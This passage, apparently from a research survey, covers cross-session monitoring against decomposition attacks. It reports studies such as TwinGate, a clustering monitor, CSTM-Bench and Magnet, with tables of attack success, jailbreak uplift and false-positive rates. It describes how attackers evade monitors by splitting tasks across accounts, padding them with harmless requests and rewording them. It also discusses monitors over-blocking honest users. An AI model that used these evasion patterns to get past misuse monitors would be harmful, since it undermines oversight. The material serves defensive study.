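2. Three strong models that rarely refused such questions answered each one. All three agreed on 4,042.
3. Claude models refused 1,227 of those.
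4. Two weaker open models failed on 50 of the remaining biology questions in at least four of five runs. A separate set covers cybersecurity.

The answer key consists of the answers that the strong models agreed on, so it may contain errors that they share.

The benchmark measures uplift, the share of questions an attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help minus the share the weak model answers correctly alone. In the main test, the weak model was Qwen2.5 7B, which scored close to random guessing, partly by design, because it was used to help select the questions. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly when the attacker asked directly, used the best of four jailbreaks, or split the question into fragments.

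| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had by far its largest advantage over a jailbreak against GPT-5. The rise in score from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker learned because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If the rewritten questions kept WMDP's four options, guessing would score 25%, and the uplift would be about 26 percentage points. With an earlier version of the splitting method, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the fragments, so many of them evidently still looked suspicious.

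Brown and colleagues then tested whether a text classifier, Llama Guard 3, could distinguish single fragments of the refused questions from single fragments of ordinary WMDP questions on similar subjects. Its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the test's prompts raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. Single fragments therefore provide some evidence of their purpose, but too little to classify them reliably.

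### Remembering the most suspicious requests

The simplest way to use a person's history is to show a classifier their last few dozen requests. This fails when someone asks many harmless questions between the fragments, because the older fragments are no longer included. Brown and colleagues instead keep the 30 prompts from each user that scored highest individually, however old they are. A language model reads these prompts together and decides whether the user is trying to do harm.

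For users who had sent 10 to 400 prompts, Llama 3 70B had an AUROC of 0.71 when judging a single prompt and 0.86 when judging a user. The fine-tuned Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Some of the gain presumably comes from simply having more evidence than one prompt provides.

Long stretches of harmless requests still caused many more false alarms, and a rough calculation suggests why. An AUROC of 0.76 means that, on average, 24% of harmless prompts score higher than a given harmful one. If a user has sent 380 harmless prompts, about 91 of them outscore a typical harmful fragment, but the store holds only 30 prompts, so only the most obvious fragments would stay in it.

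A provider could instead give the whole history to a language model with a context window of a million tokens or more. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this with a compressed memory. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 26 attacks on workplace agents, each spread over many sessions, and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios imitate the pattern of an attack, for example with a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every scenario in three ways: one session at a time, from the full log, and from the 50 entries that a ranking program rated most informative.

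Azarafrooz also made a harder version, in which another model reworded the sessions that had looked harmful on their own.

| What the judge read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
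| Memory of 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The judge missed attacks even though it had all the text, since no log filled more than 15% of the model's context window. Harmless material diluted the signs of an attack, as it also does for classifiers on long prompts. When the memory removed much of that material, the same model caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

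The totals exaggerate how well the memory combines evidence, because in 14 of the reworded attacks at least one session still looked harmful by itself. The other 12 could be detected only by combining sessions. Azarafrooz's lists of missed scenarios show that six of those 12 were caught with the memory and five with the full log. He warns that the samples are too small for precise comparisons, and every judge in the study was a Claude model.

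In both studies, the monitor received requests already grouped by user or scenario. When someone uses several accounts, the monitor must also work out which requests belong together.

### Clustering live traffic

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that groups requests from different accounts as they arrive. It is meant to do automatically what Anthropic's investigators did by hand in the 2025 espionage case. It processes each new request, together with the conversation before it, in five steps:

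1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor rates the request from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. **Embed.** An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, *e*, so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. **Assign.** The system compares *e* with the centre *c*ⱼ of every existing cluster and finds the one with the largest product *e* · *c*ⱼ. If even that product is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest cluster and shifts its centre slightly.
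4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster stores its suspicious texts, without duplicates and in order of score.
5. **Escalate.** A language model reads the new request along with the cluster's most suspicious entries, and allows or refuses the request. This happens only if the request itself scores fairly high, or if the cluster holds at least *k* texts above a minimum score and its *k* highest scores add up to more than a threshold.

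Suppose *k* is 3, the minimum score is 0.3 and the threshold for the sum is 1.2. Three accounts request A, B and C, which score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. None of these scores would trigger a review alone. If all three requests join the same cluster, their sum is 1.3 and the language model reads them together when C arrives. If C joins a different cluster, the sum stays at 0.9 and no review is triggered. Detection depends heavily on whether the encoder places the parts close together.

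Comparing each new request with cluster centres keeps the system fast. If a service has grouped a million stored texts into 5,000 clusters, each request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping all the stored texts for every request would take far longer than either.

To test the monitor, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack in which a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, coordinated separate GPT-5.2 agents on hacking exercises. The agents never saw the overall goal. On ten hard exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. The researchers hid these attacks among harmless coding and web tasks, then compared the clustering monitor with an ordinary monitor that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini.

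| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, however late. At a less strict setting, with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the clustering monitor also cut the time to detection by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This measure treats a missed attack as detected at the very end. The clustering monitor had higher recall, 85.0% against 68.3%, so part of the improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than catching them sooner.

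For about 99% of requests, the clustering monitor took little longer than the ordinary one, because few requests reached the language model that reads across accounts. Stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

The 1.47% false positive rate is a serious problem, because a service with a million conversations a day would wrongly interrupt about 14,700 of them. The harmless traffic came mostly from ordinary software and web tasks, and there is no separate figure for honest security professionals, whose work most resembles the attacks. According to the cross-account judge's instructions, its policy can block legitimate defensive work.

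Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage over an ordinary monitor persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly because the two traffic levels have different false positive rates. One would expect the advantage to narrow, since more harmless texts land in every cluster and some of them have moderately high scores. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, there would be 100 times as much harmless traffic per attack as in the larger test.

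In a two-month exercise, six people with full access to the monitor found weaknesses that led to changes in its design. They also found that it catches repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reuse similar prompts across accounts.

GLM-5, an open model, solved 90% of the same ten exercises alone, so an attacker who could run it would gain little from GPT-5.2.

### Matching requests by their hidden purpose

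General-purpose encoders place texts close together when they cover similar subjects, but parts of one task can cover very different subjects. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of a robotics project, where someone asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. To connect such questions, a monitor needs an encoder that places requests close together when they serve the same task.

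*TwinGate* uses an encoder of this kind and assumes the worst case, in which the provider can't tell which requests come from the same person. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained the encoder on requests that other models had split into fragments. For a fragment *i* and another fragment *p* of the same harmful task, the training loss is

−log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / *τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / *τ*) ]

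Each *z* is the encoder's list of numbers for a request, scaled to length 1. The sum runs over every other request *j* in the training batch, including *p*, and *τ* controls how strongly the requests closest to *i* dominate the sum. For example, if *τ* is 0.5 and the batch also contains two harmless requests whose similarities to *i* are 0.2 and 0, the loss is about 0.98 when the similarity between *i* and *p* is 0.2, and about 0.41 when it is 0.8. Training therefore moves the two fragments closer together and the harmless requests farther away.

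This scheme pulls only harmful fragments together. When Sun, Li and colleagues also pulled related harmless requests together, the system performed much worse. They included each complete harmful request in the training data because two fragments with nothing obvious in common may each resemble the whole. They left these complete requests out of the test data.

The trained encoder works alongside an unmodified one that captures the literal meaning of a request. When a new request arrives, TwinGate applies these rules in order:

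- If the unmodified encoder finds a nearly identical earlier request, repeat the decision made then. This keeps common harmless questions from triggering an alarm merely because many people ask them.
- Otherwise, if the trained encoder finds an earlier request with a sufficiently similar purpose, block the new one.
- Otherwise, allow it.

TwinGate then stores both lists of numbers and the decision.

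The dataset contains more than 3.62 million requests. It covers 8,681 harmful tasks and 250,625 harmless ones. The same three models split both kinds into fragments, so the style of the splitting shouldn't reveal which tasks are harmful. Another 603,842 requests are harmless and stand alone. On tasks outside its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one fragment of more than 76% of harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2% per request.

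TwinGate blocks a request after a single match. Requiring more matches made it slower and less sensitive at a similar false positive rate:

| Earlier matches required | Harmful tasks caught | Average position of the first blocked fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Even at TwinGate's most sensitive setting, an attacker typically receives one or two answers before the first block. Whether this matters depends on what those answers contain. In live tests, TwinGate cut an automated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%, and attackers who adapted to it succeeded at most 18% of the time.

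A match shows that two requests could serve the same harmful task, but they may come from different people. If one honest person asks for A and another later asks for B, TwinGate may block the second person. The harmless requests in its dataset come from general collections of instructions and probably rarely ask for the same components as the attacks, so the 0.2% rate is little evidence of how often this would happen. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues later tested adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering method on harmless requests that do ask for the same components.

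Memory is another constraint. TwinGate can process more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, but a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold only about 6 million stored requests. At 1,000 requests per second, it would fill up in 100 minutes. To save memory, Sun, Li and colleagues merge similar entries and discard those that have gone longest without a match. Accuracy held up when the store had room for a quarter of all requests, declined noticeably at 15% and dropped sharply at 10%. At the same rate, a quarter of 30 days' traffic would be about 650 million requests, which would need more than 100 such processors for each encoder's store.

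Liao and colleagues also train an encoder to recognise fragments of the same task, but they use it only to retrieve the *K* earlier requests closest to the new one. A language model then reads them all and judges what task they serve. The encoder, IntentAlign-MiniLM, has 22 million parameters. On reworded requests, it placed 64.9% of the related fragments among its top ten results, compared with 58.8% for the best general-purpose encoder tested, which is more than 25 times larger.

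Showing the judge more earlier requests increased its recall substantially. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, Liao and colleagues compared the retrieved requests with randomly chosen fragments that really did belong to the same task:

| Earlier requests shown | Recall with retrieved requests | Recall with genuine fragments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 40.7% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 62.9% |
| 5 | 74.1% | 76.8% |

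Liao and colleagues conclude that retrieval matters most. But the judge still missed 23% of harmful cases when given five genuine fragments, so by that point better retrieval would add little. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, raised fewer false alarms but caught only 58.5% of harmful cases when given five retrieved requests. Between 91% and 93% of Qwen3-8B's flags on retrieved requests were correct. That share would be lower in live traffic, where harmful tasks are much rarer.

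In another experiment, similar requests from different tasks reduced the encoder's accuracy more than a large volume of ordinary traffic did. Liao and colleagues hid the test fragments among 50,000 real user requests, and the encoder's top result came from the right task 95.7% of the time. When they added five similar requests from different tasks for each test fragment, the figure fell to 77.2%. Harmful fragments were much harder to match than harmless ones. In the hardest version of the test, the five encoders matched 51% to 62% of harmful fragments to the right task, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones.

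A large volume of unrelated traffic is therefore less of a problem than a moderate number of similar requests, which a busy service will always have. Errors can also hurt honest users. Liao and colleagues warn that if the system retrieves someone else's requests by mistake, it may combine them with an innocent question into what looks like a harmful plan.

### Recording what each account has obtained

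*Magnet*, Isak and Dressman's proposed detector, keeps a checklist for each account instead of looking for similar requests. Experts first list harmful tasks and the capabilities each one requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each capability as 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not. Magnet then adds these marks to the account's record with a bitwise OR, which gives 1 if either value is 1.

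Suppose a harmful task requires A, B, C and D, and the provider flags an account once it has 75% of them.

| Session | Marks for A, B, C, D | Account record afterwards | Share of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 75% |

Magnet flags the account after the third session, although no session produced more than two of the four components. Obtaining A a second time adds nothing to the record. A hundred harmless sessions between the second and third would not change the result, because their marks would all be 0. A reviewer can also see from the flag which components the account has obtained.

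Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on a balanced set of 336 scenarios. One judged each session alone, and the other kept a compressed history of the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the listed attacks, an approach modelled on CSTM-Bench. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash and the same expert list. Magnet's precision in the table is derived from its recall and F1.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
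|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Using the history clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that a checklist is better than a compressed memory. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the three-point difference in recall is about five attacks, which could easily be chance.

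A test with repeated material gives Magnet stronger support. Isak and Dressman copied one session's messages so that the copies could crowd other evidence out of the compressed history. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the detector that uses this history, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. Magnet builds its record with a bitwise OR, so copies can't remove anything from it. Its recall probably fell because the language model marks sessions inconsistently.

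Because Magnet never removes a mark, honest users' accounts also accumulate marks over time. Suppose each session of an honest professional has an independent 1% chance of producing each of the four components. The chance that the account has at least three is about 0.3% after 10 sessions and about 53% after 100. The provider could let marks expire, but an attacker could then wait until they did. The harmless scenarios in the test came from ordinary chats and failed attacks, so they don't show how often Magnet would flag people who legitimately need several components.

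Magnet also depends on a single user ID, and Isak and Dressman assumed an attacker who uses only one. If the person in the example had requested D from another account, the two records would have reached 50% and 25%, and neither would have triggered a flag. Magnet can't record a capability that is missing from the expert list, and Isak and Dressman tested it only on harms that experts had already broken down into parts.

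### What links the requests and what fails first

These systems make different assumptions about what a provider knows, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Method | What links the requests | What the provider stores | What is likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store of suspicious prompts | A stable account | The 30 highest-scoring prompts per user | Fragments with unremarkable scores drop out |
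| Compressed memory in CSTM-Bench | Sessions that are already grouped | The 50 entries ranked most informative | The ranking discards a part whose importance becomes clear only later |
| Live clustering | Similar text, across accounts | Cluster centres and suspicious texts | Parts about different subjects join different clusters |
| TwinGate | Similar purpose, across all traffic | Two lists of numbers and a decision per request | Unrelated people ask for parts of the same task, or old requests leave the store |
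| Retrieve-then-classify | Similar purpose, across a bank of past requests | The text of earlier requests | Similar requests from other tasks displace the right ones |
| Magnet | One user ID | One mark per listed capability | The person uses a second account, or the task is not on the list |

The published results don't show which method is best, because the studies used different attacks and harmless traffic and counted errors in different units. For example, TwinGate's false positive rate is 0.2% per request, while the clustering monitor's is 1.47% per conversation. If errors were independent, these rates would be about equal for conversations of seven or eight requests.

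A provider could combine methods that cover different gaps. If one account has obtained A and C and another has obtained D, an encoder trained on the purpose of requests might connect the accounts, and their joint checklist would then be 75% complete. Nobody has tested this combination. The same procedure could merge the records of two unrelated, honest users whose work overlaps and flag both for a task neither could complete.

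## What can no monitor learn from the requests alone?

A monitor may interpret every request correctly and still merge the records of two strangers, because it lacks information from outside the service about whether the answers reach the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues prove that no analysis of the requests is guaranteed to establish this, and they calculate the resulting harm to honest users.

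### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose three new accounts each send one request. The first asks how to book a room for thirty people, the second wants a note asking people to keep a secret, and the third asks how to get a friend across town without telling them why. The accounts might belong to an office manager, a couple expecting a baby and a man about to propose. They might also all belong to one person planning a surprise party, who combines the answers. The service receives the same words from the same accounts at the same times in both cases, so a monitor cannot tell which case is real from the requests alone.

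Sun and colleagues distinguish visible groups from access coalitions. A visible group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from one account. An access coalition is a party that can combine a set of answers. The harm depends on the coalitions, but the monitor can observe only the groups. The two can differ because one coalition can use many accounts, and one shared account can serve several people who never compare answers.

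The proof compares the monitor's decisions in the two worlds, one request at a time. The first request is the same in both, so the monitor makes the same decision. The second request and the history before it are also the same, so the decision is again the same, and this continues to the last request. Randomizing the decisions doesn't help, because the probabilities are the same in both worlds. If the monitor allows all three requests, the party planner gets a plan in one world and nobody does in the other. If it blocks one, it has either stopped the planner or turned away an honest stranger, and the requests alone can't show which.

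More sophisticated analysis of the requests doesn't change this. An activation monitor can't tell the two worlds apart, because the same text produces the same activations in both. This also applies to embeddings, classifier scores, summaries, draft replies and any retraining on the traffic, because computation on data can't add information that the data didn't contain (the data processing inequality). These signals can help a monitor recognise what a request is for, but not where the answer goes.

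Glukhov and colleagues' 2023 argument concerned filters that check one text at a time. They expected methods that combine several sources of information to have the same weakness, but did not analyse them. Sun and colleagues' argument applies even to a monitor that remembers every request the service has received.

In the two-worlds argument, the same traffic can come from either world, but the two worlds need not be equally likely. If accounts that ask for A, B and C within a minute of each other usually belong to one person, a monitor can use that pattern. How well this works depends on how often honest traffic has the same pattern.

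### The price of stopping an attack

Sun and colleagues base their calculation on an ideal defender that lacks only the knowledge of who combines the answers. It has the full history, the exact visible groups and unlimited computing power, and it knows which part of which harmful task each request would supply. A real monitor working from the same requests and account data can do no better.

Suppose an attacker needs three parts, A, B and C, to complete a task, and 40 honest people also ask for A, 25 for B and 10 for C. Withholding any one part stops the attack, so the defender chooses C, which affects the fewest honest people. It sees 11 requests for C and can't tell which is the attacker's. To be certain of stopping the attack, it must block all 11, including the 10 honest ones. For a 50% chance, it must block 5 honest requests on average.

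For an attacker who requests each part once, the best achievable result is

ASR = max(0, 1 − *B* / *D*)

- ASR is the attack success rate on the task where the attacker does best.
- *B* is the average number of matched benign requests that the defender blocks during one attack campaign.
- *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task with certainty. To find *D*, take the least requested part of each task, count the matched benign requests for it, and add up the counts.

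In the example, *D* is 10. The formula assumes that different tasks don't share parts, and that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for the same part.

The dataset has 91 harmful tasks with 365 parts between them, and 11,393 matched benign requests. *D* is 1,998, so complete protection means blocking 1,998 / 11,393 = 17.54% of the matched requests. If the provider will block only 1% of them, *B* is about 114, and

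ASR = 1 − 114 / 1,998 ≈ 94%

The defender achieves this by blocking the least requested part of every task in about 6% of campaigns, chosen at random, and blocking nothing in the others. A defender that cared about average success across tasks could focus on the tasks that need the fewest blocks, and stop a quarter of the tasks by blocking 2.23% of matched requests. But every part has at least ten matched requests, so 114 blocks could fully stop at most 11 of the 91 tasks.

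More honest users wouldn't change these percentages if demand for every part grew at the same rate, because *D* would grow in proportion to the total. Overlap between tasks helps the defender, since blocking one part can stop several tasks. When Sun and colleagues merged parts until 80% were shared, the percentage for complete protection fell from 17.54% to 13.41%.

### Regular customers

A service that can recognise its honest users can prevent attacks while blocking far fewer benign requests. Suppose a security firm asks for C every day from the same account, while the attack comes from accounts with no history. The defender can block the first request for C from each unfamiliar account and allow later ones. If every part has one stable group of honest users like this, the ideal defender reduces attack success to zero by blocking about 0.80% of matched benign requests (91 of 11,393, or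 one per task).

At the other extreme, every honest piece of work comes from a new account, and complete protection again requires a budget of 17.54%. The requests are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how they are grouped. Real services presumably fall in between. Sun and colleagues randomly grouped the honest requests in 800 ways and tested a rule that blocks newcomers, with a budget of 1%. Median attack success was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%.

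Repeated attempts reduce the gain. Even with one stable group per part and a 1% budget, attack success rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

The average of 0.80% also combines customers whom the rule affects differently. It blocks one request from a regular customer and then no more, but it blocks every new customer who asks for C, at least the first time. A fast-growing service would therefore block a larger share of honest requests than one whose customers rarely change.

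### What the tested monitors achieved

Sun and colleagues then tested real monitors on synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose and two to six parts that software could check automatically. Of 491 candidates, 262 met the conditions for their catalogue and produced a working result when the separate answers were combined. The main dataset contains the 91 tasks that had at least ten matched benign requests for every part.

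Language models wrote the matched requests, each of which asked for the same function as the attacker's request but in an honest setting. A request qualified only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. In each round of the experiment, one request for each part counted as the attacker's and the rest as honest. These roles rotated while the text, order and accounts stayed the same, so a monitor could not succeed by recognising how attackers write.

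Sun and colleagues allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ordinary requests. They set the thresholds on separate calibration tasks, then tested the monitors on 21 of the 91 tasks and on 23 further tasks from eleven new families. The table shows attack success with one attempt per part. Most of the monitors are adapted from published methods.

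| Monitor | Attack success, main test | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, new families | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model reading the current request | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
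| Cumulative judge | 97.6% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge shown descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge reading neutral records of past requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Checklist filled in by text similarity | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact checklist for all traffic | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Monitor told who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

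No realistic monitor stayed within both limits and stopped more than a few percent of attacks. The cumulative judge did best on the main test, but 97.6% of attacks still succeeded. On the new families it stopped nearly all attacks, but only by blocking almost two-thirds of matched benign requests. Poorly fitting thresholds were only part of the problem. When Sun and colleagues chose thresholds with hindsight on the new families, the lowest attack success rate was 96.3% with 1% of matched benign requests blocked, and 60.3% with 10% blocked.

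The last two rows isolate the cause, which is missing information about who receives the answers. The exact checklist is told which part of a task each request supplies, and it keeps one record for the whole service. It stops every attack, but it also combines requests from strangers and so blocks 22.3% of matched benign requests. With hindsight, a defender could have lowered this to about 17% on the same data by blocking the part of each task that affected the fewest benign requests. When Sun and colleagues instead gave the checklist a separate record for each visible group, and the attack came from unconnected accounts, it blocked no requests and so failed to stop any attacks. The monitor in the last row is also told who receives the answers, and it stops every attack without blocking any benign requests.

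Sun and colleagues also compared the rates at which each monitor blocked the attacker's requests and the matched benign ones. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new families, the median ratio of the two rates was 1.03. A monitor that blocked at random among requests for the same part would have a ratio of 1.

### A shared prefix that made detectors look nearly perfect

Some of these monitors at first seemed able to tell the attacker's original requests from matched benign ones almost without error because of a flaw in the dataset. All 11,393 matched requests began with the same 162 characters, and none of the attacker's originals did. Sun and colleagues then removed this prefix and the long background passage it introduced. The table shows AUROC before and after the removal, where guessing gives 0.5.

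| Detector | With the shared text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 0.9999 | 0.489 |
| Clustering across accounts | 0.998 | 0.502 |
| Cumulative judge | 0.991 | 0.533 |
| Judge shown descriptions of harmful tasks | 0.972 | 0.519 |
| Checklist filled in by text similarity | 0.9999 | 0.512 |

The detectors had learned to recognize requests from the program that generated the honest examples. Similar clues to an example's source may inflate results on other benchmarks that produce harmful and harmless examples in different ways. Until someone has checked for such clues, a high score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence that a detector can recognize harmful requests.

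Rotating the roles kept this clue from revealing the attacker in the main experiment, because a request with the prefix could be either the attacker's or an honest one. The flaw also exposes a weakness in how Sun and colleagues tested the monitors. The four that used a language model as judge read only the first 400 characters of each request. For 2,488 of the 2,491 matched requests in the main test, those characters contained only background, so the judge never saw what the person was asking for. The judge was also small, with 2 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how a strong model would do with the full text. The exact checklist is better evidence for the limit, because it makes no mistakes about what a request provides.

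### Why clustering and intent matching did better elsewhere

Clustering and TwinGate both worked fairly well in the studies that introduced them. The clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues caught more distributed attacks than an ordinary monitor with the same false positive rate, and TwinGate caught about three-quarters of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. These studies and the limits paper tested different situations. They don't reflect a dispute between rival groups, since the same researcher led both the limits paper and the work on TwinGate.

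| Study | Honest traffic | What connects an attacker's requests | Traces the attacker leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering monitor | Ordinary coding and web tasks | Similar text and signs of suspicion | Many steps, with reused material |
| TwinGate | General instructions that passed a safety filter | Similar hidden purpose | Several fragments, plus failed attempts in live tests |
| Limits experiment | Requests for the same parts, plus ordinary traffic | Nothing that honest requests lack | About four requests per task |

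The honest traffic probably matters most. For TwinGate, Sun and colleagues removed every harmless request that a guard model flagged, which would have excluded many honest questions on sensitive subjects. Brown and colleagues used a policy that forbids hacking exercises, so a student working through one would have counted as an attacker. In both studies, few honest people can have asked for what the attacker needed.

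The formula for the ideal defender predicts good results under those conditions. If no honest user asks for one part of a task, that task adds nothing to *D*, and the defender can block that part without harming anyone. A monitor then only has to recognise that part, which TwinGate and the clustering monitor are designed to help with. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern in their retrieval tests, where similar requests with other purposes hurt retrieval more than a large volume of unrelated traffic did.

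A monitor can have a low false positive rate on general traffic and still block many of the honest requests from a small group. Suppose one honest request in 1,000 asks for a part of some harmful task. Blocking every such request would add only 0.1 percentage points to the monitor's overall false positive rate, which could still be below 0.2%. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations of the limit, matched requests were just 0.061% of honest traffic, so blocking a quarter of them would have affected about 0.015% of all honest requests. A provider might accept that figure for the service as a whole, but the people affected could be security professionals who get the same refusal every week.

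The studies also make different assumptions about which requests belong together. Clustering and intent matching link similar requests. This works if most people who ask for related parts are attackers, but it fails if many are unrelated users with honest purposes. Monitors that read a single conversation have a much easier task because all its answers normally go to the same place, so the limit doesn't cast doubt on their results for tasks split within one session.

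Real text may reveal more about its author than the limits experiment assumed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a method that matches pseudonymous profiles using only what people write. A language model extracts clues about identity, searches for candidates with similar profiles and reasons about the best matches. The tests included linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and matching two halves of one person's Reddit history. Years of posts contain far more clues than a few lines about a programming function, so the method might do much worse on isolated requests. Still, the results show that accounts can differ in ways a monitor could use, contrary to the assumption behind the 94% figure.

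The attacker's habits also explain part of the gap. At a less strict setting, the 99th-percentile time to detection for Brown and colleagues' monitor was about 25 harmful steps. An attacker who needs only four requests gives such a monitor far less evidence. In their red-team exercise, six people made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs, and the monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Brown and colleagues say that their method helps when fragments leave enough repeated, related evidence, but that it "does not solve" distributed misuse. In TwinGate's live tests, the attacker's failed attempts stayed in the store and made later fragments easier to match.

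Even an incomplete monitor can make attacks harder. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) points out that monitoring across sessions forces an attacker to manage more identities, coordinate outside the service and ask less from each account. It recommends that anyone testing such a monitor state which accounts and sessions it could combine. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether high recall applies to one account, one provider or all of an attacker's activity.

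### How far the limit applies

The two-worlds argument is a proof that holds wherever the service can't observe who combines the answers. It doesn't cover evidence from outside the requests, such as a verified identity or a trusted record of what someone did with an answer. The percentages are much less general, because they come from a dataset that Sun and colleagues constructed.

All the tasks are synthetic programming exercises related to cybersecurity. Other kinds of misuse may be harder to split or may require parts that few honest users would request. Even among these exercises, only 262 of 491 worked when split with no monitor present, and the experiment kept only those. The 100% success rate without a defence therefore results from this selection and is not an estimate of how often splitting works.

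Individual monitors also performed poorly partly because of how they were adapted. As first adapted, TwinGate read only 64 tokens of each request, while the attacker's typical request had about 1,300. After Sun and colleagues corrected this, nearly all its similarity scores were above 0.999, which left no useful threshold. Settings that met the 1% limit on matched requests blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary traffic. TwinGate's developers had trained it mostly on much shorter questions, so a version trained on long programming requests might recognise them better, but it still could not distinguish the attacker's need from an identical one.

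The most important unknown is how often honest users ask for the same parts as attackers, and whether they do so from established accounts. Sun and colleagues set the number of matched requests and their grouping as experimental conditions, because public datasets don't show who shares answers or which accounts belong together. Liao and colleagues could not measure how common these attacks are because they lacked access to private production logs. A provider could search its own logs for requests for each part of a known harmful task and count how many came from regular customers. Blocking a part that hardly anyone but attackers requests would affect few honest users. But if thousands of new customers ask for every part, a provider that relies on the requests alone must either turn many of them away or let most attacks through.

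## What would cross-session monitoring require of a provider?

To combine evidence from separate sessions, a provider has to keep a record of past requests. It must decide what to record, how long to keep it, which identity to file it under, who may read it and what to do when a record looks suspicious. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published answers to several of these questions, and Anthropic changed some of its answers after business customers objected.

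### What to store

The full text of conversations is the most useful record to keep. When investigators discover a new way of splitting a task, they can search old conversations for it, and when engineers improve the monitor, they can rerun it on the same conversations. Stored scores allow neither, because they reflect only what the monitor was built to detect at the time.

Storage space is not the main obstacle. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day and keeps its records for 30 days. With invented but plausible sizes, the totals are:

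| Record of each session | Size | Total for 30 days | What the provider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, 5,000 tokens | 20 kB | 600 GB | Nothing |
| Summary, 200 tokens | 0.8 kB | 24 GB | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Embedding, 768 numbers | 3 kB | 92 GB | Exact wording and much of the logic |
| Marks for 100 capabilities | 13 bytes | 0.4 GB | Anything missing from the list |
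| One suspicion score | 4 bytes | 0.1 GB | The reason for the score |

If every session were an agent run of a million tokens, the text would take about 120 terabytes, which is still manageable for a company that runs frontier models. Searching old records while a user waits is harder, because the index has to be kept in fast memory.

The main risk of keeping text is the damage it can do if the wrong person reads it. Smaller records expose less, but they aren't anonymous. Anyone who has an embedding and the encoder that made it can embed guesses about the original text and see which comes closest. A capability record is easy to explain, but one showing that an account obtained part of a phishing kit could harm an honest person if it leaked.

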